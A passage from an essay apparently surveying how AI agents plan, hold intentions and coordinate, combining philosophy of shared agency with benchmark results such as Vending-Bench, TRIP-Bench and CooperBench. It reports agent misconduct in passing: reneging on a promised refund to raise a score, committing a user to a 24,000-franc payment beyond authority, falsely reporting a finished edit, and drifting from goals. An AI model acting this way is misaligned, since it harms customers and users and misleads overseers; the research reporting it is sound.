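Results from inside AI companies are lower too. The Russian site iXBT reports OpenAI's figures for its own research work in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for serving models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*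 estimates from such data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI.

These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's. The 80% threshold is stricter, and staff who know a system well finish a task faster than the outsiders METR hires, so the same task counts as shorter. The staff may also delegate harder work as the models improve. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to use a benchmark horizon to predict how an agent will do on a particular firm's migration.

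### From stacking blocks to competing with a planner

Researchers can test planning itself with problems where a program can check every step. In Blocksworld, for example, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A plan is valid only if each move is possible when it is made and the blocks end up in the required arrangement.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 produced valid plans for only about 12% of such problems on average. Models did worse when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, which suggested that the models were drawing on familiar examples. In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved nearly 98% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and about 53% of the disguised ones, but struggled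 with longer plans.

By 2025 the general claim that language models can't plan was out of date. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave GPT-5 problems from an international planning competition, and it solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Disguising the names in the problems still made the models perform worse, though less so than in earlier studies.

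*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested systems in October 2026 on both planning a task in advance and carrying it out. It used 50 tasks described in ordinary language, such as moving patients between hospital wards, while a hidden formal model determined which actions were possible. In the offline version, the system had to submit a complete plan. In the online version, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any time, but one impossible action ended the attempt.

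The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline and 40% online. The online version should have been no harder, because an agent that wrote the whole plan from the description before acting would provably do at least as well as it did offline. Instead, the agents began acting before they had a complete plan, and they checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare these agents to the bold agents of Kinny and Georgeff, which didn't stop to reconsider. The comparison is imperfect, because a bold agent has settled on a plan and these agents often had none. Adding a second run of the model as a critic didn't help either. The critic was given the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state directly.

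Ten of the tasks were impossible, for instance because the only truck in a city was missing. The systems recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts. They wrongly called a task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

The scores are weak evidence of how well agents plan in late 2026, because they come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller models that don't reason at length. The 40 solvable tasks were also too few to confirm the apparent gains from some prompting methods. The test design is more useful than the scores because it distinguishes an agent that can't find a plan from one that could have found it but acted too soon, which a success rate alone can't do.

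### Planning inside the model

A written plan may not reflect how the model reached its next action, so some researchers look for plans in the model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. In the first line, a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity already represented possible final words for that line, including "rabbit" and "habit".

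When the researchers then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line leading up to that word, although "green" doesn't rhyme. The represented word therefore influenced the words before it, much as an end guides the choice of means. This is good evidence of planning, but only over a single line of verse. It doesn't show that the model would keep its choice if a better option came up, or still have it in a later session.

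Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that when GPT-6 Astra had to answer directly, its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though the tasks were almost too easy to give a precise figure. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028. The test measured only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the model represents later steps in advance. But an engineer who reads only the agent's written reasoning could miss a fair amount of planning.

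### Drifting from a goal

An agent with a good plan may still drift from its goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated stock market and then exposed them to competing goals. They compared each agent's behaviour with a neutral baseline to help separate the effect of pressure from ordinary variation. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). All the agents drifted to some degree, especially when they had to adapt over a long run under pressure. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting.

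Later models resist direct pressure well but can pick up goal drift from another agent's history. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents mostly did so, even under pressure to pursue something else. But when the researchers started them from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the stronger agents often failed to correct course.

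This could easily happen in the migration. Suppose the firm switches to a better model on day eight and gives it the full history, in which the old model repeatedly skipped checks. The new model might never have started skipping checks on its own, but it may treat the history as an example of how to do the job. Chowdhury's GPT-5 agents did better when a short summary replaced an outdated history, but a summary wouldn't be enough here if it described skipping checks as normal practice.

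### Running a business for a year

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep a simple simulated business going. The agent gets $500 and a vending machine with a small daily fee, and must order stock, set prices and refill the machine. No single step is difficult, but the run continues for months of simulated time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But even the best models had runs that collapsed. Typically, an agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to refill the machine, and then did irrelevant things instead of checking again. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so lost memory alone can't explain them.

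In a later version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in early 2026. But in one run it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. This raised its final balance, and so its score. An agent can therefore pursue its overall goal steadily while dropping smaller commitments it makes along the way.

### When a traveller keeps changing the trip

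*TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep a plan in order while a user revises it. The agent plans a trip to two or three cities, using 18 tools to find transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A second model plays the user. The hardest conversations have up to 15 user turns and can require more than 150 tool calls.

Under strict scoring, the itinerary has to meet every requirement. Loose scoring still requires a feasible trip but allows two lapses in planning and one broken user request. GPT-5.2, the best of the models tested, scored as follows:

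| Tasks | What makes them hard | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Short trips with few requirements | 66% | 49% |
| Medium | More days and requirements | 55% | 13% |
| Long conversations | The user reveals the requirements bit by bit | 44% | 14% |
| Impossible requests | The user asks for something impossible and later withdraws it | 18% | 0% |
| Unclear wishes | The user is vague and corrects the agent later | 20% | 0% |
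| Two versions | The user switches between two itineraries or merges them | 36% | 10% |

No model met every requirement in the tasks with impossible requests. In these tasks, an agent has to notice that a request is impossible, return to a workable version once the user relents, and keep the other changes. Readers can't tell from the final score which of these steps went wrong.

A comparison with single requests is more informative. When the models received all the requirements at once, they were about ten percentage points better at rules that affect the whole trip, such as visiting attractions during opening hours. On the two hardest sets the difference exceeded 20 points under loose scoring. So a good part of the difficulty comes from keeping the plan consistent as it changes, not from making a plan that satisfies the requirements. (For local details such as a hotel's cancellation policy,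 the back-and-forth could actually help, because the user's feedback let the agent fix mistakes.)

Shen and colleagues published these results in February 2026, and GPT-5.2 is now several generations old. Current models would probably score higher, so the figures are better evidence of which changes cause problems than of how severe those problems are today.

### Finishing a task and holding an intention

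An agent can finish a long task without holding an intention over time. Suppose the migrating agent ranks all its options afresh every hour. If moving the addresses always ranks first, the agent will move them, and an observer couldn't distinguish it from an agent that decided once and kept to its decision. A tester would have to change something to tell the two apart.

The functional roles that Bratman gives intentions suggest what to change. While the agent is moving the addresses, a tester could run copies of it with four kinds of interference:

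- **Distraction.** Forty messages arrive about unrelated faults. The agent should deal with any that are its job and go back to the addresses.
- **An incompatible offer.** The firm's calendar shows a free slot for moving the phone numbers, which would save a few minutes but leave the addresses half copied. The agent should rule this out without a long comparison.
- **Missing means.** The copying tool stops working. The agent should look for another way to move the addresses.
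- **Loss of the goal's point.** The firm finds that another department already has all the addresses in the new format. The agent could still copy them, but it should stop, or at least ask.

The four results belong together. An agent that never changes course will pass the first two tests and fail the last. One that follows the newest message will do the opposite. The size of the offer matters too, since an agent that ignored a tool that saved three days would be stubborn, not committed. Existing tests cover only parts of this list:

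| Test | Distraction | Incompatible offer | Missing means | Loss of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original tasks | Little | No | Sometimes, as in debugging | No |
| Goal-drift simulations | Yes | Partly, through competing goals | No | No |
| Vending-Bench | Partly | Not directly | Yes, when stock is late | No |
| TRIP-Bench | Yes, in long conversations | Partly, when the user switches versions | Partly | Partly, when the user withdraws a request |
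| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | No | No | Only where no other means exist | No |

Two other travel benchmarks cover some of what is missing. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' *Trip+* (2026), agents have to revise minute-by-minute itineraries after unexpected disruptions, which tests whether they can find new ways to reach their goals. Tests of 18 models found consistent shortcomings in the quality of the trip for the traveller. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) includes requests that no agent could fulfil.

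The last column of the table is the weakest. Impossible tasks only test whether an agent drops a goal it can't achieve. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent would pass such a test but fail the one with the addresses, where the goal is easy to achieve but no longer useful. Chowdhury's changed hotel requests come closer, because some finished work loses its purpose while the agent could still use it. However, the user tells the agent about the change. A harder test would require the agent to infer the change from a notice in the firm's files.

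### Locating the failure in a whole run

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes a more general way to find out which capacity failed. A tester would score an agent's whole run, including its tool calls, notes and revisions, from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria. The tester would get these scores by changing the task or its surroundings and comparing the runs.

| Criterion | Part of the agent | How a tester could probe it |
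|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Control of the loop | Make relevant and irrelevant edits to the task, and see whether only the relevant ones change what the agent does |
| Temporal continuity | Memory | Insert facts that contradict later ones, or extend the run beyond the context window |
| Multimodal coordination | Tools and sources of information | Remove tools or sources one at a time, and see whether the full set beats the best single one |
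| Adaptive interaction | Planning | Put different kinds of error into tool results, and see whether the agent changes its approach to suit |
| Metacognitive monitoring | A level that oversees the run | Vary the difficulty, include impossible tasks and ask the agent to predict its results |

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of a set of trial migrations. One forgets its agreement about the name field whenever the job exceeds its context window, while the other remembers everything but repeats a failing copy command until time runs out. The first should score low on temporal continuity and the second on adaptive interaction, and better notes would help only the first. Upreti and colleagues therefore want to report all five scores without averaging them, and they predict that agents with the same success rate but different profiles will fail in different ways when firms use them.

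They have not yet tested that prediction. The paper from October 2026 sets out definitions and procedures and leaves the experiments to future work. (It does cite earlier results, such as those from MIRROR, as reasons for giving monitoring its own score.)

The profile would cover much of the list for testing intentions. Irrelevant edits distract the agent, faulty tools take away its means, and impossible tasks show whether it can give up. The profile has no specific test of whether an agent rules out an attractive offer that conflicts with its plan, or whether it drops a goal that is still achievable but pointless, though a tester could add both.

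The scores may not locate the failure as neatly as the table suggests. If a tester extends the run beyond the context window and the agent loses its plan file, the agent may also stop adapting to errors because it no longer has a record of what it was trying to do. A memory fault would then lower the planning score. Adaptive interaction is also weak evidence of planning, since an agent that switches tools after every error may have no plan. Researchers could check how well the scores separate these faults by deliberately damaging one part of an agent, such as its notes, and seeing whether only the matching score falls.

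## What must agents intend in order to act together?

Most tests of long tasks give one agent a job to do alone, but the database migration succeeds only if the work of two agents fits together. Their work might fit because each agent predicts the other well, or because the two are working together.

*Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) extends Margaret Gilbert's example of walking together to show that people can coordinate well, and all know that they are doing so, without acting together. Two friends are walking down Fifth Avenue, and a stranger happens to be walking beside them at the same speed. Each knows what the others are doing and does what seems best given that, which is roughly what game theorists call an equilibrium. The stranger might even want to hold one of the friends up, and keep pace only because he sees no way to do it.

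Bratman answers that the friends share an intention to walk together. He builds this shared intention out of ordinary intentions that each of them has, suitably connected. He claims that his conditions are enough for acting together, but allows that there may be other ways to do it. He also limits them to small groups in which nobody is in charge.

### Bratman's conditions

Suppose the joint activity is getting the new database and the new software to work together. Each agent must intend that the two of them do this, and also intend its own part. If the migrating agent intends only to move the records, splitting the customer's name into two fields doesn't conflict with its intention, even though the split will break the software. If it also intends the joint result, the split is inconsistent with that intention, and means-end coherence requires the agent to find out what the software needs.

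Each must also intend that the result come about partly through the other's intention. Bratman imagines two people who each intend that they go for a walk, but plan to make it happen by coercing the other. The migrating agent would be like them if it planned to take over its partner's account and write the software itself.

Their more detailed plans have to fit together too, and each partner has to intend this. Suppose two people intend to go to New York together, but one means to drive and the other plans to trick the driver onto the train. The trickster wants company but doesn't care whether their plans for the journey are compatible. The migrating agent would do something similar if it wanted two name fields and falsely told its partner that the firm had ordered them. Partners don't need identical plans or the same reasons for taking part.

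Someone who intends a joint activity also intends their partner's contribution, so they have some reason to help if the partner gets stuck. The second agent might ask for some old dates that it needs to test its invoice screens. If the migrating agent could send them in a minute but ignored the request, that would suggest it never intended the joint result. Bratman requires only a minimal willingness to help, because helping can be too burdensome.

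Each partner's intention must also depend on the other's, so that, other things equal, it lasts only as long as the other's does. Two travellers' intentions might depend on each other because the trip would be no fun alone, because each needs the other's help, or because they have exchanged promises. Without this dependence, the migrating agent might keep arranging its tables for a partner days after the firm had moved that partner to another job.

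As they work, the partners must respond to each other in ways that serve the joint activity. Two soldiers fighting to the death respond closely to each other, but they aren't pursuing anything together. Similarly, the agents wouldn't be cooperating if each followed the other's updates closely only to make sure the other got the blame for delays.

Finally, all this must be common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If each agent intends the joint result but thinks the other is indifferent, neither will propose a weekend of joint testing.

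In a lecture published in 2022, Bratman reduces the list to five building blocks and derives the willingness to help from the others. He also allows that these complex intentions may be only implicit. A partner may simply think "we're doing this together" and be disposed to notice and regret a failure to support the other.

The attraction for a designer is that an agent that already plans well for itself needs no new kind of state to act with others. It needs intentions about the joint activity and its partner, and the norms it already follows then do much of the work. (Whether joint action could come before individual planning is a separate dispute.)

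### Can one agent intend what two will do?

David Velleman objected to Bratman's account on the grounds that intending something means settling whether it will happen. Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes *Two (Failed?) Objections to Bratman* set out the argument. If the migrating agent's intention settles whether the two agents will test the system on Saturday, its partner has nothing left to settle. But if the partner has a say, the migrating agent can't settle the matter alone, and so can't intend that they test the system.

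Bratman replies that the two intentions together settle whether the joint test happens, because each intention depends on the other to persist. The migrating agent can expect that if it keeps its intention, its partner will too, and that the test will then go ahead. That gives it enough control to intend the joint test without taking control away from its partner.

Bratman requires only that each agent's intention depend on the other's to continue. One agent can therefore form its intention first and start by proposing a time, so the two don't wait forever for each other to commit.

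### Searle's "we-intentions"

In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), Searle argues that intentions of the form "we intend" are primitive, so no set of "I intend" intentions adds up to one. He compares people who run to a shelter when it rains with ballet dancers who make the same movements as part of an outdoor performance. He thinks the difference is in the dancers' minds. Each has a "we-intention", and the intention to run to the shelter derives from it.

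A we-intention is still a state of one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Searle holds that someone could have the intention "we are pushing the car" while hallucinating a companion.

The example of a pass play in American football supports Searle's view. No player can execute one alone, so it seems odd to say that a single player intends it in the ordinary way. The play is also cooperative by nature, so a theory that explained cooperation by each player's intention to perform it would be circular.

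Bratman replies that people can have ordinary intentions that "we" do something, provided they can expect those intentions to lead to the joint action. To avoid circularity, he starts with activities he can describe without assuming cooperation, such as walking side by side, and adds his other conditions. People who can already share such intentions can then use the idea of sharing in more complex ones, such as an intention to have a conversation.

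Searle's account also has trouble with coincidences. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, imagines three strangers in different places who each dream that an angel has ordered them to join unknown partners in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge. By chance they all set off their explosives at about the same time and destroy it. Each seems to have the we-intention Searle requires, but they didn't intentionally destroy the bridge together. Bratman's account doesn't count this as acting together, because none of them knows about or responds to the others. It is also more useful to an engineer, because it specifies the parts of a shared intention, whereas Searle treats the we-intention as primitive.

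### What partners owe each other

Marta and José are walking to the bank together when José announces that he is going home. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, points out that Marta is in a position to rebuke him and demand that he keep walking, which isn't obviously true of a bystander. On Gilbert's account, the two are jointly committed to pursue their goal "as a body", which means acting, in the relevant ways, as a single person with that goal would. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it. Unless they have some other understanding, neither can cancel it alone, and each owes it to the other to carry on.

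This case favours Gilbert because Bratman's conditions allow José to change his mind. If he did, his intention would end, Marta's would probably end too, and they would no longer share an intention. Yet Marta seems to have a stronger complaint than having wrongly predicted what José would do.

Bratman agrees that partners usually have obligations to each other, but he traces them to ordinary morality. José, for example, has an obligation to Marta because he has given her an assurance and she has relied on it. Bratman denies that acting together always involves such obligations. Two fans of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, might sing together after each has said "no obligations". If one stops, the other may be surprised but has no right to complain.

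The singers are not a counterexample to Gilbert's view, because she allows partners to agree at the outset that either may leave. Coercion is a harder case for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gilbert thinks people have these obligations even to partners who forced them to join in. She adds that the obligations aren't moral, so someone could have one and still be morally right to walk away. This makes her view consistent, but it is less clear what force such an obligation has.

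Gilbert also holds that Marta and José could have the collective goal of reaching the bank while each secretly plans to abandon the walk. Bratman can accept that their agreement creates obligations. But the agreement wouldn't explain coordinated walking in the way a shared intention does, because their individual intentions would lead them to abandon the walk.

An engineer may want to draw on both accounts, because each agent needs intentions to guide its work and protection against a partner that changes its plans. Even if programs can't owe each other anything, a harness can block any change to the name field until the second agent consents. That gives the second agent much the same power over the agreement that Marta has in Gilbert's account.

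### The duty to inform

Computer scientists also had to decide when one member of a team may stop. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never will. Giving each member of a team such a goal isn't enough. Suppose both agents have the goal that staff can read the old invoices in the new system, and on day nine the migrating agent finds that the only disk holding them has failed beyond repair. It can now drop the goal, but its partner, which doesn't know about the disk, may spend three more days on the invoice screens.

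With Nunes, they therefore defined a joint persistent goal, which lets a member stop pursuing the goal but not leave without a word. The definition uses a weaker kind of goal. In its simplest form, an agent *x* has a weak goal that *p* if one of three things is true:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{WG}(x,p) \equiv\ & \big(\neg\text{BEL}(x,p) \wedge \text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p)\big)\\ \vee\ & \big(\text{BEL}(x,p) \wedge \text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond\,\text{MB}\,p)\big)\\ \vee\ & \big(\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p) \wedge \text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond\,\text{MB}\,\Box\neg p)\big)\end{aligned}$$

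MB means that the team mutually believes something. Either the agent is still pursuing *p*, or it believes that *p* is true or impossible and wants the whole team to believe the same.

A team has a joint persistent goal that *p* if its members mutually believe that *p* isn't yet true and that they all want it to be. They must also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that *p* is true or impossible. A fuller version also lets them stop when the reason for the goal no longer holds. When the migrating agent discovers the failed disk, it stops working on the invoices but still has to tell its partner.

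The duty also lets each agent rely on silence. If the second agent has heard nothing, it can assume the migrating agent knows of no reason to stop, so it doesn't have to keep asking.

Silence is less informative if messages can get lost. The migrating agent may need an acknowledgement to know that its warning arrived. The second agent may then need to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on. A practical system has to rely on something less than perfect mutual belief, such as a log that both agents read before each session.

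This duty is weaker than the one Gilbert describes, because the migrating agent has to inform its partner but doesn't need the partner's consent. Still, the agent can't escape the goal just by sending a message. If it would merely prefer other work, the joint goal remains, because the invoices can still be done and haven't been.

### Shared plans and early systems

A joint goal doesn't determine how the partners should divide or plan the work. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus addressed this in the 1990s with their theory of SharedPlans. Partners can have a partial shared plan if they agree on some of the steps and on how they will work out the rest. One partner can also plan its own step without explaining every detail. The second agent needs to believe that the migrating agent can find a way to convert the old dates, but it doesn't need to know the method.

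Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending to do something from intending that something be the case, such as that a partner succeed. An agent with the second kind of intention has reason to help its partner and to avoid plans that would get in the partner's way. If the migrating agent intends that the invoice screens work, it should offer the old dates when it sees that its partner needs them, and it shouldn't schedule a long copy during its partner's only test.

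In the mid-1990s, Nicholas Jennings used joint intentions to coordinate programs that managed an electricity network. His agents committed to a common goal and a common plan, and had to tell the others if they found reason to abandon either. In his experiments, agents with these rules coordinated better than agents without them, particularly when joint plans were likely to fail.

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes STEAM, a system that combines ideas from joint intentions theory and SharedPlans. When a step requires the whole team, the members must agree on it and form a joint intention to carry it out. They then form joint intentions for its parts, and the resulting hierarchy resembles a partial SharedPlan. If a step turns out to be impossible, they form a joint intention to replan, so that no member keeps following the old plan.

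In an earlier simulation, Tambe had seen a team of helicopters send a scout ahead and wait for its report. The scout crashed, and the others went on waiting because nobody had written a rule for that event. STEAM gave agents general rules for teamwork, which Tambe used for two kinds of helicopter mission and for simulated soccer.

STEAM also limits the duty to inform, since a team that announces everything may have little time for anything else. Roughly, an agent sends a message if

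$$\text{chance the partner doesn't know} \times \text{cost of the resulting mistake} > \text{cost of the message}$$

Suppose a message takes one minute of the second agent's time, and acting on outdated information would waste an hour. If there is a one in five chance that the second agent hasn't heard about a change, the expected loss is 12 minutes, so the migrating agent should send the message. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes and the migrating agent can stay silent, but then the second agent can no longer treat silence as a guarantee that nothing has changed.

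These systems showed that programmers could write rules for teamwork once and reuse them for different jobs. Their designers could also make every member follow the same rules, an advantage that many current agents lack. Language-model agents can write a helpful warning without a special rule, but we need tests such as CooperBench, which pairs up coding agents, to find out whether they do so reliably.

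### Partner or tool?

The firm's staff also work with the migrating agent and might describe it as a colleague. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses Bratman's conditions to examine such relationships and to work out who is liable when they go wrong. In one case, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He had authorised the agent to arrange access, but not to commit him to a payment of that size.

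Yao thinks current AI systems create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They adjust to feedback, break the user's goal into steps and keep track of a long exchange. But in Yao's view they don't form we-intentions or have normative commitments, and they can't take part in common knowledge.

Yao mostly asserts this without arguing for it, and the Davos case doesn't establish it. If we define intentions by their function, the agent failed because it didn't make its plan fit its user's. It could have asked before agreeing to pay. An agent would meet several of Bratman's conditions if it reliably asked in such cases, helped when its user got stuck and told the user when a goal had become impossible.

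The person has to meet the conditions too. A manager who would be just as happy with a script wants the records moved but doesn't intend that this happen through the agent's intentions. For that manager, the agent is a tool, however well it plans. The dependence may also be one-sided, because the agent should stop if the firm cancels the migration, but the firm can use another agent if this one stops. The relationship also falls outside the cases Bratman set out to explain, because the firm is in charge. He excludes a school trip led by a teacher for the same reason. The two agents fit his theory better because neither is in charge of the other.

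A partnership with the firm is even harder to form on Gilbert's account, because the agent would need the standing to object if the manager cancelled the project without its agreement. Few managers would accept that the agent had this standing.

According to Ludwig, Searle accepts that a mental state must be conscious or involve a disposition to produce a conscious state, so a system with no conscious states couldn't have a we-intention. Its user could still have one, just as a person who hallucinates a companion can. The case where only the user has a we-intention may be the riskiest, since Yao notes that people who treat an AI system as a competent partner tend to trust it with more and supervise it less.

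The same system can be a tool at one stage of a job and closer to a partner at another. If the manager dictates each command, the agent is a tool. If the manager sets the deadline and the agent chooses the order of the tables, they are planning jointly in Yao's sense, though the agent may still only be serving the manager's plan. They come closer to sharing an intention if each adjusts to the other. For example, when the agent reports that the invoices will take longer than expected, the manager might move the staff training to fit, and the agent might then reorder its tables so that the trainers have data to use.

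## How well do AI agents coordinate when tested?

The migrating agent and its partner do different jobs on one system, and either can break the other's work without noticing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts pairs of coding agents in a similar position. It contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each has to add a different feature. The researchers wrote code that contains all the features to confirm that they can coexist. But the reference solutions conflict in 77% of the tasks, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code.

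Each agent works on its own copy of the code and sees only the description of its own feature. It can message its partner at any time, and the message enters the partner's context at the next step. When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes both features' tests, which the agents never see.

Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, while a single agent that had to build both features succeeded in roughly half. This is a relative drop of about 50% for the strongest models. The paper also gives an average drop of 30% across all the models. The average is smaller because it includes two small Qwen models that did badly even alone, so their success rates had less room to fall.

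The agents may have failed because they coded poorly, or because splitting a job makes it harder for anyone. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues looked only at tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half of these when working in pairs. Pairs of human developers solved nine tasks in ten under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents. People may also have been better at coding, so the first result is stronger evidence of a coordination problem.

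Larger teams did worse still. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if each agent independently succeeded 83% of the time, which would roughly match the two-agent result, teams of three would succeed 57% of the time and teams of four 47%, both clearly above the actual rates.

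### Why messages didn't help

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. For four of the five models, messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes can't be combined. But pairs that could send messages were not significantly more successful than pairs that couldn't.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write. To avoid a merge conflict, agents have to agree on who changes which lines, and messages worked well for that. When an agent stated a plan in its first turn, conflicts occurred 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise. But the features also have to work together. One pair divided the lines successfully and still failed because the agents never discussed what values their code should use. The two agents in the migration could make the same mistake if one stored dates with the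 day first and the other read them with the month first. Their changes would merge without conflict, but the invoices would be wrong.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. They attributed 42% to expectation, meaning that an agent knew its partner's plan but didn't take it into account. In one run, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner described where the related code would go. The first agent then worked as if that code wouldn't exist.

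Another 32% were failures of commitment. In one, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report because it couldn't see the agent's copy of the code. The agent may have dropped its intention, but it would have behaved the same way if it had lost the edit without noticing.

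The other 26% were communication failures. For example, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and got no answer, so both continued on assumptions that might not match.

A reply doesn't mean the agents have agreed, either. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent warning its partner not to copy a section of its code, because that would cause a conflict. The partner answered politely and in detail that it would add the complete section. Bratman's conditions for acting together require each agent to fit its plan to the other's, but the partner only acknowledged the warning.

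### Later models and other ways of pairing them

Later models had the same trouble when messages were the only link between agents. The CooperBench project tested GPT-5.5 agents on 50 of the tasks, and pairs solved 13 while a single agent solved 24. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks, of which plain pairs solved 13 and a single agent solved 26.

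Pairs did much better when they could exchange code as well as messages. With Git, a standard tool for tracking and merging changes, the GPT-5.5 pairs solved 28 of the 50 tasks, more than the single agent. On the full set, however, CooperBench (2026) found that such pairs solved 51% and a single agent 56%. Sharing code also led to a new kind of failure, in which the agents copied from each other until both submitted the same code with one of the features missing.

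A more structured team, in which one agent led and both shared a task list and a folder, solved 61% of the full set. After its partner finished, the lead typically worked for another two minutes, merging the partner's code into its own and rerunning tests. The project then removed one element at a time on the smaller set. Without the shared folder, where the agents could see the actual state of the work, successes fell from 31 to 15. Without the task list, they fell to 20.

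Du and colleagues went further with a system called Relic, in which agents propose rules after repeated problems and the surrounding software enforces the ones they adopt. A rule might require someone to review any change to code that others rely on. Pairs using Relic solved 28 of the 47 tasks. Beating the single agent by two tasks could easily be luck, but more than doubling the score of plain pairs is harder to dismiss. (Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. If nobody can pass those, all the success rates on the full set are too low, but the ratio between pairs and single agents is unaffected.)

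### When nobody owns the whole job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents look after safety as well as a single agent does. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

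The team had a project manager that divided the work and eight coders that couldn't message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those of a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't use a model's capability, or its results on one task, to predict how safely a team of its copies will behave.

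Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem if they discovered it. In the migration, one agent might compare every name and the other might test its screens on sample data, while neither opens a real customer's record in the new system.

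When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average lead on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. That fits their explanation, but they didn't assign the behaviours at random, so something else could have caused both the behaviours and the gap. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one model.

Several plausible remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety, and a group chat helped only some models. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Appointing a lead restored much of the testing and fixing. The document hardly affected either, but seems to have helped by making the coders more cautious.

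### Agents that work for different people

The agents in CooperBench were building one program, but many agents will share resources with agents that serve someone else. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator acting for all the users with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could communicate. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of their four settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

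| Setting | What the users share | Coordinator | Team | What went wrong in the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | A budget for running AI jobs | 64% | 30% | In large teams, most agents never acted |
| Software release | Machines for testing fixes | 92% | 81% | Agents often merged less valuable fixes first |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | A full calendar | 85% | 70% | Agents offered a later day and left routine appointments in place |

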